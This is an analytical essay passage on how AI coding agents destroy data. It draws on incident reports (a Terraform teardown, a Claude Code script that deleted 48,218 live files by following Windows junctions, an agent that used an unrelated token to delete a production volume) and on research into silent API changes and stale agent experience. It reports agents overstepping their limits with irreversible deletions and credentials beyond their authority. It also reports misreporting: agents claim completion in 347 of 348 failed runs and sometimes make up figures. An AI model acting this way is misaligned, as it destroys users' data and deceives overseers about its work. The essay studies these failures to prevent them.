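This case gives better evidence of the agent's reasoning than PocketOS does, because Grigorev quotes what the agent wrote before it ran the command. The agent correctly believed that Terraform is normally the right tool for removing what Terraform has built, but it was mistaken about which resources were on record that evening. No training data could have included that information, because the agent had changed the record minutes earlier by replacing the file. Still, a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the mistake, since the agent had unpacked the archive itself and so had at least some of the information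 it needed to notice the danger.

Grigorev overlooked the swap too. He read the agent's explanation, thought it logical and let the command run, even though he knows Terraform well. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that he teaches it. He had also rejected the agent's good advice to keep his new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, and had combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

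### The loss of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, so the details now come from press reports. These agree closely on the numbers, but they all rely on the developer's account in that post.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was making eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data, with instructions to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy, which meant clearing out the old one. Besides ordinary files, the old copy contained 614 junctions that led back to the live files. A junction is a Windows folder that looks like any other but leads to a folder elsewhere on the computer.

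The agent wrote its own script for the deletion. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, explains that the script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, which are similar to junctions, but the safeguard did not cover junctions. The script followed the junctions and began deleting the live files behind them. Of the 55,550 files it removed, only 7,332 belonged to the old test copy. It also destroyed the local git data that the developer might have used to recover the rest. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

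The agent's training had evidently taught it that a deletion can follow a pointer out of the target folder, and its script included a safeguard against this, but the safeguard did not suit the junctions on this machine. Though Microsoft publicly documents what junctions are, the agent could learn only from the machine itself that this folder contained 614 of them and where they led. A directory listing would have shown both.

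### Was the agent or the infrastructure at fault?

Many people who have examined such losses put the blame elsewhere. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), Will Madden calls them "tool failures" rather than agent failures, though he was writing for Prisma, which makes database tools and has an interest in that conclusion. Crane presented his incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Grigorev called his own loss "my fault", and most Reddit commenters on the loss of the 48,000 files blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on another machine.

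They have a good case, because people run into the same traps without an agent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer found that a database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted one with the same `volumeDelete` request, and it was the one that held the production data. antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) does not mention whether an agent took part. A Railway employee replied that such requests deleted data immediately and that the 48-hour period applied only to the website. Earlier, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, the customer tlonny had described often wiping test volumes and fearing that one day he or she would wipe a production volume and lose the backups too.

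This reading explains the size of the losses very well. If Crane's token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the request. If the 48-hour delay had applied, he could have undone the deletion the same afternoon. Both protections work even if nobody understands why the agent acted as it did, and both would also have protected antjanlaban. For a company that uses agents today, the most effective response to these particular accidents is probably to make changes like these and keep backups that don't depend on the system they protect.

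It does not explain why the agent sent the request. The agent had a staging problem and no instruction to delete anything, and Railway offered a way to look up a volume's details first. Missing knowledge may also be only part of the fault. Using a token from an unrelated file is a question of authority, and an agent could do that even if it knew exactly what the volume contained. Rerunning the task with one line added to tell the agent that the volume also holds production data would help separate the two problems, but Crane reports no such test.

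Abdelwahab argues that people know production and staging differ, while agents often do not. He offers no measurements, and antjanlaban's loss suggests that people can get this wrong too. We can't tell from the published incidents whether people or agents err more often, because those incidents became known for being spectacular and nobody has counted the deletions that went well. The difference in how people and agents learn is clearer. An employee who has spent a year at PocketOS will probably know which volume runs the business, but an agent starts each session without that experience unless somebody has stored it.

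Permissions also depend on the local knowledge that the agent lacks. Someone has to decide what each token may do, and Crane believed his token was for domains. Grigorev's agent had permission to delete the duplicates. A permission system could have protected the real platform only if someone had marked it as protected, which Grigorev did afterwards. The developer with the test copy had to let the agent delete files in it. A rule confining deletions to that folder would have helped only if its author had remembered that a path that starts inside the folder can lead out of it.

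## Outdated knowledge: tools whose behaviour has changed

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to `volumeDelete` requests. The change came after Claude Fable 5's training cutoff, so if the model learned the rule at all, it learned the old one. This error is on the safe side, because an agent that treats a deletion as final will be more careful than necessary. If Railway had instead removed the delay, an agent relying on the old rule would delete volumes on the assumption that it had two days to recover them.

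An agent's knowledge of its tools becomes outdated as the tools change. Some of that knowledge is in the weights, which include nothing from after the training cutoff. The rest accumulates in use, in the earlier part of a conversation, in saved notes and in scripts the agent keeps for later. Notes can go out of date within an afternoon, but an operator can read, date or delete them, which is hard to do with a single belief in the weights.

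### Loud and silent changes

A change to a tool is loud if using the tool the old way produces an error. For example, a Python program that calls a removed function stops with a message naming that function. A change is silent if the tool still accepts the old request and the reply looks the same, but the effect is different.

An agent can learn about a loud change by trying the tool, because the error corrects its belief and the failed call usually has no other effect. After a silent change, the tool's reply teaches it nothing. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a calendar service takes an event's participants in a field called `attendees`, and the service replies "accepted" to every request, whether or not it recognises the fields. The reply has probability 1 whether or not the agent is right about the field, so by Bayes' rule its confidence should stay at 0.95 × 1 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1)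 = 0.95. An agent that wrongly assumes the service rejects unknown fields would put 0 in place of the last 1 and become 100% sure, even if the attempt had failed. To find out whether the request worked, it has to make a different observation, such as opening the event and checking who is in it.

Many real services also accept slightly wrong requests without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent such requests to the APIs of commercial services from 27 vendors. APIs are the interfaces that programs use to send each other requests. One service searches for people by job and company size. A search for `vp` at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people, while the same search for `vice_president` returned no people and no error. Writing the range as `51-200` instead of `51,200` returned 160,884 people, the same number as leaving the range out, so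 the service had evidently ignored the filter.

Whether an invalid request failed silently depended on where the vendor had written the rule it broke. Some rules are in a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted inputs, which software can check before processing a request. Others are written only in prose for human readers. Excluding requests that a service interpreted correctly anyway, none of the 111 that broke a schema rule failed silently, but 44 of the 61 that broke a prose rule did. In a separate check, four of five services ignored a parameter that their schema did not list. When a vendor renames a field, the old name becomes such a parameter. Li and colleagues also examined 2,501 public API descriptions and found that only 15.2% of parameters had any rule that software could check.

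The contrast between the two kinds of rule is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, because all the requests passed through a platform called Monid. Its checking software raised 110 of the 111 errors, and such software can enforce only machine-readable rules. The researchers disclose ties to the organisation behind Monid. They tested incorrect requests to services as they stood, not services that changed over time, and every service only looked up information. But the 44 silent failures, the finding that matters here, happened at the vendors after the requests had passed Monid's check.

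Agents mostly did not notice when a tool's behaviour had changed. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

### Old code in the weights

A model can be out of date even about changes that came before its training cutoff, because its training text mixes code from many years. A function is deprecated when its maintainers advise against using it and may later remove it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which 37.4% of GPT-3.5's generated API calls were to deprecated functions. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the figure is a poor guide to current models, but training text still mixes old and new code.

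Telling the model about the change is an obvious but incomplete remedy. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes that Python libraries made after December 2023 and asked 11 models to write code using each changed function. When the models were given a short note on the change, 74.64% of the programs adopted it at least partly, and 42.55% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the second figure to 66.36%. Prompting the models to reason or to review their own code helped further, by about 11 points.

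Outdated knowledge explains only part of this. Of the programs that failed to adopt the change, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left the new one out. In 97 of the 270 changes, the function was entirely new, so the models could not have learned an earlier version. The models, which include CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are also several generations behind the current ones.

A separate program can replace deprecated calls with current ones in the finished code, but this leaves the old knowledge in the model's weights. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (Tran, Vu and Nguyen, 2026) instead trains the model away from the old call and towards its replacement, and reports fewer deprecated calls and more correct replacements. Both methods require someone to know about the change and supply the right replacement, which is feasible for a popular public library but hardly feasible for a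 company's internal tools.

Models handle small interface changes fairly well when the current interface is in the prompt and nothing contradicts it. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) altered the tool definitions given to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks. Renaming parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, leaving outdated examples in the descriptions lowered it by 1.3, and adding one extra tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7.

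Most of the failures were also easy to detect. The model failed 22 tasks in this set that it had previously got right, and 45 in a second set of 200 tasks with heavier changes. A simple validation program flagged 20 of the 22 and all 45, usually because the model had left out a required field or the name of the tool. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then sent the validator's errors back to the model so it could correct them, which raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the first set and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the second. Repeating the request without this feedback raised accuracy by only one or two points.

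A belief about a tool can also become outdated when the tool itself hasn't changed. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to name a version for each library they used. The versions they chose were typically 9 to 31 months older than the models' own cutoffs. Depending on the model, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks in which it named versions included at least one version with a publicly known security vulnerability. For example, version 41.0.3 of the Python library `cryptography` has seven known vulnerabilities. It still installs and works as it did when it was released, but people have since discovered that it is unsafe.

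In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's cutoff. Training on newer data would therefore not have been enough, because the models kept choosing popular old versions even when the warnings were also old. Asking them in general terms to choose safely made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an outside source worked.

### How experience stops an agent from checking

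The most careful experiment on silent changes concerns the knowledge an agent picks up in use. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each came in pairs of versions that differed in a single detail:

- The field for participants is `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other.
- An event has an end time in one and a duration in the other.
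- Priorities run from `urgent` to `low`, or from `p0` to `p3`.
- Priority 1 is the highest, or priority 4 is.
- Day 0 is Monday, or it is Sunday.
- January is month 1, or it is month 0.
- The length of an event is in minutes, or it is in seconds.

Real tools also differ in these ways. Day 0 is Monday in Python's date functions and Sunday in JavaScript's, and interfaces to the task manager Todoist differ on whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest.

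Each run ended with a task such as scheduling a meeting. In one group, the agent had first completed a similar task on the same version of the service (valid experience). In another, it had done so on the other version (out-of-date experience), and in a third it had no earlier task. The agents gained this experience by doing the earlier task themselves, and the researchers kept only the attempts that worked. The service gave the same "accepted" reply to a request written for the wrong version as to a correct one. The agent could always search the current documentation and look up what the service had stored. Six models did 12,624 runs, of which the researchers excluded 136, nearly all because the agent never completed the earlier task.

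In some runs, the documentation gave the range of a number ("an integer from 1 to 4") but not its meaning. In those runs, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, those with valid experience 100%, and those with out-of-date experience 23%.

With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of runs, depending on the kind of change, and agents with valid experience succeeded in every run. Outdated experience lowered the success rate to 26–49%. The rate was 49% even when the tool definition in the prompt listed the new field or value. One agent noticed that `duration_minutes` was no longer listed and reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent reported the task as done.

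The agents failed because they had stopped checking. When only the documentation gave the field names, every agent without experience searched it before writing anything, but at most 6% of agents with experience did. Agents with experience were no more likely to search when their experience was out of date. Success depended almost entirely on looking at the stored result afterwards. When the tool definition showed the change, or complete documentation explained the new meaning of a number, agents used the old form and then looked at the result in 97 runs, and succeeded in 94 of them. They used the old form without looking in another 184 runs, and failed in 183.

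Storing the experience outside the conversation helped somewhat. The gap between success rates with valid and out-of-date experience was 53 points when the earlier task was in the conversation, 27 when the agent had written itself a note, and 30 when it had saved a reusable script. Success after a change fell as experience increased, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

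When documentation is incomplete, agents are still usually better off relying on their experience with a tool. If the tool has changed with probability c since the agent last used it, relying on experience succeeds with probability (1 − c) × 100% + c × 23%. This beats the 63% success rate of an agent without experience as long as c is below about 48%, and few tools change that often between two uses. With complete documentation, agents without experience do almost as well as those with valid experience, so remembering the old call mainly saves a search.

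The experiment has limits. The services are invented, the tasks are short, and each pair of versions differs in one detail, whereas real updates tend to bring several changes at once, as do the benchmarks that alter many tools together. The six models are mostly small or inexpensive, and they varied widely. Qwen3.8-Flash looked at the result after every write and almost always recovered. MiniMax-M3 never looked when the documentation was complete, and it succeeded in only 5% of the runs where it had a typed definition and an out-of-date experience.

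### What agents assume without experience

The main effect in *Experience Rot* concerns text in the prompt, not pretraining. Every group used the same models with the same weights, and no training text could have described services that the researchers had just invented. Only the group without experience is relevant to pretraining, because those agents had little to rely on beyond incomplete documentation and the pretrained prior.

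The models followed the usual convention. Every run succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% did when it was month 0. Every run got an event's length right when the service counted in minutes, but only 17% (12 of 72) did when it counted in seconds. All 12 were runs of Qwen3.8-Flash, which succeeded in every run without experience. The other five models got the length wrong in all 60 of their runs.

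The agents' prior expectations were less one-sided where conventions conflict. Agents succeeded in 86% of runs with one numbering of the weekdays and 43% with the other, and in 71% and 49% of runs with the two directions of priorities.

A strong default assumption can also keep an agent from looking something up. When agents without experience had complete documentation and had to set a priority, they searched the documentation in 92% of runs and succeeded in 97%. For weekdays, they searched in 49% of runs and succeeded in 78%. In all 16 failures, the agent used the other numbering without opening the documentation. Agents with out-of-date experience failed in the same way far more often, but here the misleading belief came from training.

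Li and colleagues found that models could fill gaps in one commercial service's documentation but not in another's. One vendor did not document which language codes its search accepted, but all the models correctly used the standard two-letter codes. Another vendor's search accepted about 18 department names, and its description gave only one as an example. The models had to guess the rest and were wrong on all 88 attempts. Pretraining fills such gaps very well when the vendor follows a public standard, but an agent cannot tell from an "accepted" reply or an empty result that a vendor does not follow one.

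### The remedies and their cost

Xu and colleagues tried several ways of getting agents with out-of-date experience to notice that a tool's behaviour had changed. In every case, the experience was in the conversation.

| What the researchers added | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 / 4.8 |
| New version number and update notice | 50% | not tested | 3.9 |
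| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | not tested | 4.0 |
| Same instruction, in the user's request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 / 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the user's request | 99% | not tested | 2.9 |
| Service returns what it has stored | 79% | not tested | 4.6 |
| Instruction to check the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 / 10.6 |

(Where the last column has two numbers, the second is for incomplete documentation. Agents with valid experience needed 2.9 and 3.1 calls.)

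An announcement that the service had changed had very little effect, even though it included the date of the update and where to look. An instruction in the system prompt to open the documentation made things worse. In the earlier task, 98% of agents opened it, but only 4% opened it again in the final task. Having read the documentation for the old version seems to have made them more confident in it. In a similar run, one agent reasoned that it already knew the format "from the previous search".

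Placing the same instruction next to the request solved the problem when the documentation contained the answer, but barely helped otherwise. When nothing had changed, the instruction led agents with valid experience to use 3.6 calls instead of 2.9 and read 40% more input, with no gain in success.

Checking the result was the only remedy tested that helped substantially under both conditions, but it took more than twice as many model calls as valid experience did. The agents still made the wrong request first, then looked at what the service had stored and corrected it. Checking afterwards is a form of trial and error, so it suits only actions that the agent can undo, such as adding a calendar entry. An agent that deletes the wrong files or emails the wrong people will discover its mistake too late.

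Studies that use a hand-written history for the agent can miss most of the failures that follow a change in a tool. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that included a check of the result, the success rate after a change was 88% instead of 46%, because the agents copied the check along with the outdated call.

### Repairs that run but give the wrong result

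An agent can check a program's result before it matters by testing the program on a copy or in a sandbox, but the test has to include a case that the change affects. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Accepted but Wrong*, using updates to three widely used systems: the programming language Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database SQLite. They wrote 73 tasks in which a small business program has to keep producing the right result after an update. Some updates cause a visible error, while others change the program's behaviour without one. For example, a label that used to print as `Priority.HIGH` now prints as `3`, or Python's `sum()` becomes more accurate, so its totals no longer match those already in a ledger.

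The researchers first drew up a menu of possible repairs for each task and ran every one of them. A check on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding a single input chosen to exercise the documented change cut this to 6.5%. As one would expect, typical inputs did worst on silent changes, where they let through 57.1% of wrong repairs, against 29.7% for loud ones. (This breakdown was not part of the original plan.)

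These percentages depend on how many bad options are on the menu and how obviously bad they are. On a larger menu, the typical inputs let through 27.8%, and the extra input reduced that to 4.5%. Chen and colleagues therefore also had models write whole programs. Typical inputs let through 51.7% of the wrong gpt-oss-20b programs that ran without errors, and the extra input cut this to 11.4%. GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger model, wrote few wrong programs, but they were much harder to catch, with corresponding figures of 71.3% and 48.1%.

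The extra input came from the release note, so choosing it required knowing what had changed. An agent with an outdated belief does not know this, and its own tests may repeat its mistake. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote tests for its own repairs, 33.0% of its wrong repairs passed, compared with 17.0% when GPT-5.6-luna wrote the tests. Both models had read the release note. Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference is due more to the test writer's capability than to a blind spot for its own errors, but they base this on a small post hoc comparison.

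Missing release notes did not always reduce performance, however. GPT-5.6-luna found a correct repair for 37 of 45 Python tasks with the notes and 37 without them. It also solved three of four tasks about a version of SQLite released after its likely training cutoff. The old program and the stated requirement often contained enough information to work out what the new version needed. A model can sometimes avoid the consequences of an outdated belief by paying close attention to what the result should be.

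### Which changes are hazards

Most of the changes in this research cause failures rather than serious harm. A call to a removed function does nothing. An agent that omits a required field gets an error and can try again. In the benchmarks, the worst result of choosing the wrong tool was a wrong answer. Changes that cause errors become dangerous mainly when they interrupt a task partway through, as when a script deletes the old copy of a file and then stops at the outdated command that should have written the new one.

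Silent changes are more dangerous because the agent carries on, but even these are often only a nuisance. If a service ignores a field that adds something, such as the participants of an event, it does less than the agent wanted, and someone will notice that nobody has been invited to the meeting. The harm can be greater when the service ignores a field that limits the request, because it then does more than the agent wanted. When the people-search service dropped the filter for company size, it returned 160,884 records instead of 28,417. That made the search results misleading, but a deletion service that dropped the same filter would erase 132,467 records that the agent had meant to keep. Many tools also have an option to show what a command would do without doing it. If the vendor renamed that option and the tool ignored the old name, an agent trying to be careful would carry out the action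 it wanted to preview.

A parameter that accepts the same range of numbers but changes their meaning can be just as bad. An agent that mistakes seconds for minutes in a calendar tool will book a meeting that is far too short. If a backup service switched from days to hours, an agent that entered 30, meaning days, would lose every copy older than 30 hours. Neither *SilentProbe* nor *Experience Rot* tested anything of this kind, so there are no figures for how often agents would make such mistakes. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but an agent might be more careful with a deletion than with a calendar.

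The old library versions are already a hazard. A known vulnerability does harm only if the program exposes the vulnerable code and somebody attacks it, but most of the versions with known vulnerabilities had at least one that security databases rate as high or critical, and the program runs with no sign of it.

One change in *Experience Rot* affected the default recipients in a mail service. A reply that did not specify its recipients went only to the sender in one version and to everybody in the other. An agent relying on the old default could have sent a private answer to a whole group. But the agents with out-of-date experience specified the recipients every time, and all of them succeeded.

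## Hazards with no precedent

An agent cannot look up an unprecedented hazard, because no record available at training describes a hazard of that kind. Its chance of foreseeing the danger depends on how new the danger is. By contrast, an agent with an outdated belief about a tool can often find the current rule in the documentation.

### Three degrees of novelty

The mildest form of novelty is a new instance of a known kind of hazard. Suppose a vendor releases a storage tool with a `purge` command after the model's training cutoff. The training data doesn't cover this tool, but it does cover many others whose `purge` command permanently deletes data. The model can reason by analogy, because the new command shares the features that made the old ones dangerous.

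A hazard that arises from a new combination of known parts is harder to foresee. For example, a company may run a clean-up program that deletes files nobody has opened for a year, and also store contracts that it must legally keep for ten years. Neither practice is dangerous alone, but the program will delete many of the contracts because people rarely open old ones. A model that has never read of such a loss can still predict it from how each part behaves, provided it considers the two together. Considering every combination is difficult in a large system, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

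A hazard has a new mechanism when it causes harm through a process that no available text describes. How novel a hazard is depends on what the observer knows. To someone who knows no chemistry, bleach and ammonia produce gas through a new mechanism, while a chemist might see a new combination of familiar substances.

Analogy fails when the features that make two cases look alike are not the ones that cause the harm. The model then predicts that the new case is safe because it resembles safe ones. Two well-documented twentieth-century cases show how far experts got when they faced the same problem.

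### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), but the bomb produced 15. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) estimates that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

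Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the miscalculated yield to scientists not realising how much the lithium fuel would contribute. The usual account is that they assumed lithium-7, the more abundant form of lithium, would take no useful part in the explosion, when fast neutrons turn some of it into more fuel. If so, a model trained on the literature of 1953 would have learned the same false belief.

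But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that reactions in lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own programs. The paper does not include the figures, so outsiders cannot check them. Bates and Chadwick suspect errors elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the true cause may never be fully understood.

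Scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The first paper to report part of the reaction appeared on the day of the test, and by July Los Alamos had raised its estimate of the reaction's likelihood more than sixfold, mostly using existing measurements. Bates and Chadwick think scientists should have expected the reaction from what they knew by 1954. A model trained on the earlier literature could therefore have learned both the experts' neglect of lithium-7 and the facts needed to challenge it.

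The unexpected yield was also not the main reason for the harm to the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet found that, before the test, the bomb's designers had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which was "not expected" but was needed for safety planning. The task force used the maximum possible yield to plan protection for people and the most probable yield to plan protection for equipment. William Ogle, who led its scientific group, used an even higher limit to set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved their crews.

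The safety plan failed because planners misjudged where the fallout would come from. They expected dangerous debris to fall from a column about 15 miles wide, and thought that whatever rose into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, would contribute little. But the explosion lifted about ten million tons of pulverised coral, and much of it fell from a cloud about 100 miles wide. Some particles collected at Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 100 miles away, were half a millimetre across.

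The theory behind the plan came from small explosions in Nevada, on towers or in the air. In those explosions, the rising fireball drew dust into the stem of the mushroom cloud. Bravo exploded on a reef, so the debris went straight into the fireball and up to the top of the cloud. Ground explosions, large yields and coarse particles were all familiar by then, but the theory did not cover their combined effect.

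After the Bravo test, Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian claimed that his theory, which simply scaled up the fallout from an earlier ground explosion in Nevada, would have revealed the danger. Kunkle and Ristvet answer that scientists had done this scaling months before the test. The Nevada explosion was nearly 14,000 times smaller than Bravo, and the scaled-up map showed the inhabited atolls far from dangerous fallout. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defence agency, so they had a stake in the question, but they reproduce the map, so readers can check it.

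A model trained on the planners' reports would probably have repeated their forecast. It might also have learned to treat the forecast as unreliable, because the planners had little confidence in scaling up from Nevada. But many of the relevant documents were classified, so a model trained only on public text would have had less information than the planners had.

Today's models have a different problem. They can learn the wrong lesson from the accident because the public record contains conflicting explanations of it. Besides the lithium explanation, many accounts blame a sudden change of wind, which the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told the press about that March. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the winds that mattered differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees. Someone who believed the wind explanation might think that a better weather forecast would make a similar test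 safe, but every test in the series at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. Mario José Molina*, the chemist Sherwood Rowland asked whether science knew enough to predict what would happen to such a gas after its release. In 1974 he and Molina published an answer. CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

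1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can repeat the reaction, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone from CFCs, but the warning was enough to bring restrictions on their release, according to the US Department of Energy's Office of Science.

Scientists had correctly identified CFCs as the cause of ozone loss, but they did not foresee the worst of the damage. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences assessment suggested a global loss of 5–9% over 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. Three years later, British scientists reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had fallen by about 30%, as Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* recounts. No study had predicted a loss in that part of the atmosphere. The Australian Antarctic Division's *25th anniversary of the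 discovery of the ozone hole* dates the start of the decline to the mid-1970s, around the time Rowland and Molina published their warning.

The theory had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995* explains that water and nitric acid condense into clouds in the extreme cold over Antarctica, and that reactions on the cloud particles release large quantities of chlorine. When sunlight returns in spring, it drives the destruction of ozone. The hole surprised researchers because they had barely begun to study such reactions in the stratosphere, according to *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole*, a history by the US agency NOAA. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, and research flights in 1987 provided definitive evidence for it, according to the climate-science site RealClimate.

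Solomon (1999) later compared the two kinds of loss. About 10% of the ozone near an altitude of 40 km had disappeared, as the original theory predicted, while about half of all the ozone above Antarctica disappeared each September.

Theory can therefore give a useful warning before anyone has seen the harm, even if it gets the size and place wrong. Restricting CFCs was the right response to both kinds of ozone loss. The earlier work also made the Antarctic hole easier to explain. In the Academy of Achievement interview *Mario Molina*, the chemist says the hole was unexpected but researchers needed only a few years to understand it.

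However, this warning still depended on some trial. Industry was already releasing CFCs when Rowland asked where the gas would go, and the answer relied on what chemists had learned from harmless laboratory experiments. A model trained on the chemistry of 1973 might have had the facts to make the same prediction, but someone, or the model itself, would still have had to ask the question.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

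An agent's operators can sometimes estimate how often new types of incident will occur without knowing what they will be. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type as roughly the share of past incidents that are the only one of their type. If 12 of 200 recorded incidents are the only one of their type, the chance is about 6%.

This follows from treating each of the 200 incidents in turn as if it came last. An incident then looks new only if none of the other 199 is of the same type, which is true of 12 of the 200. If type i has probability pᵢ and the observations are independent, the chance that the next observation after the first n is of a new type is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. The expected share of the n observations whose type appears only once is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same when n is large. The earlier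 result on invented birthdays relies on the same reasoning.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort the incidents. PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and the developer with 48,218 missing files all lost live data to an agent. If these losses count as one type, none of the three incidents is a one-off and the estimate is zero. If a shared disk, a swapped state file and a Windows junction count as separate types, all three are one-offs and the estimate is 100%. Three incidents are far too few for a real estimate, but estimates from larger collections also depend on how the incidents are sorted. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the next new type will be.

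The rule of three estimates an upper bound on the probability of an event that has never happened. After n independent trials without the event, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, because the chance of n such trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when the probability p is about 3/n. After 1,000 deletions without a loss, the upper bound on the probability of a loss per deletion is about 0.3%.

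In the earlier server example, checking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a loss exceeded 0.0001. An agent would need about 30,000 independent deletions without a loss to bring the upper bound on that chance down to this level. Deleting 30,000 files from one well-backed-up server would not count, because those deletions are very little evidence about a server without backups.

Both methods work only if the future resembles the past, so they fail when the environment changes. Suppose the 6% estimate is correct for existing tools, but 30% of next year's incidents involve new tools whose failures are all of new types. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is then 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 34%, which no one could infer from the 200 old incidents.

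The rule of three would have underestimated the risk of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. British scientists had measured ozone there since 1957–58, covering roughly 17 springs before the decline began. If those springs are treated as independent trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/17, or about 18%, on the chance of a severe loss in any one spring. Yet once the losses began, they came every year. Chlorine had been building up in the atmosphere the whole time, so the springs were not repeated trials under the same conditions.

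### Hypotheses with zero probability

An agent also has to recognise a new hazard when evidence of it appears. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an agent starts with odds of one to a million that a command deletes files outside its target folder. Three independent observations, each 1,000 times more likely if the command does this, raise the odds to one to a thousand, then to even, then to a thousand to one. If the agent starts with odds of zero, no amount of evidence can raise them.

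The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement that logic alone cannot prove or disprove. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

Early language models had a version of this problem. They predicted each word from the few words before it, so a sequence missing from the training text got a probability of zero. Their builders corrected this by moving a little probability to unseen sequences, sometimes with the Good–Turing method. Modern models give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, but an agent can still fail to consider a danger. It usually compares a short list of explanations, and one missing from the list has no influence on its decision. Evidence then only moves the agent towards the best explanation on the list, even if all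 of them are wrong.

### Keeping some probability for the unknown

An agent can partly avoid this by reserving some probability for "something not on my list". Suppose it is deleting a test folder when free space unexpectedly rises on another disk. It assigns a prior probability of 69% to another user deleting files there, 30% to a wrong reading, and 1% to anything it hasn't thought of. The chance of a rise at just this moment is 0.001 if another user is deleting files and 0.0001 if the reading is wrong.

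To update the reserve, the agent also needs to know how likely the rise would be under an explanation it has not thought of. If it guesses 0.1, the reserve grows from 1% to about 58%, which is a good reason to stop. If it guesses 0.001, the reserve grows only to about 1.4%. The result depends heavily on a number the agent has to make up, and an overconfident agent may also make the initial reserve too small.

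A model can compare a surprising reading with another measurement, but the second measurement may be the faulty one. NASA's satellite data showed low Antarctic ozone in October 1983. RealClimate reports that NASA was slower to publish these findings because a group at the South Pole had read the wrong channels on its instrument that season.

Even a rough reserve can give an agent reason to keep a copy, work in small batches and stop when something unexplained happens. An agent with 10,000 files to delete could start with ten and look for effects elsewhere. Any unexpected damage will then probably be smaller and easier to repair. But this works only if the harm shows up quickly, and a small trial release of CFCs, for example, would not have shown that they damage the ozone layer.

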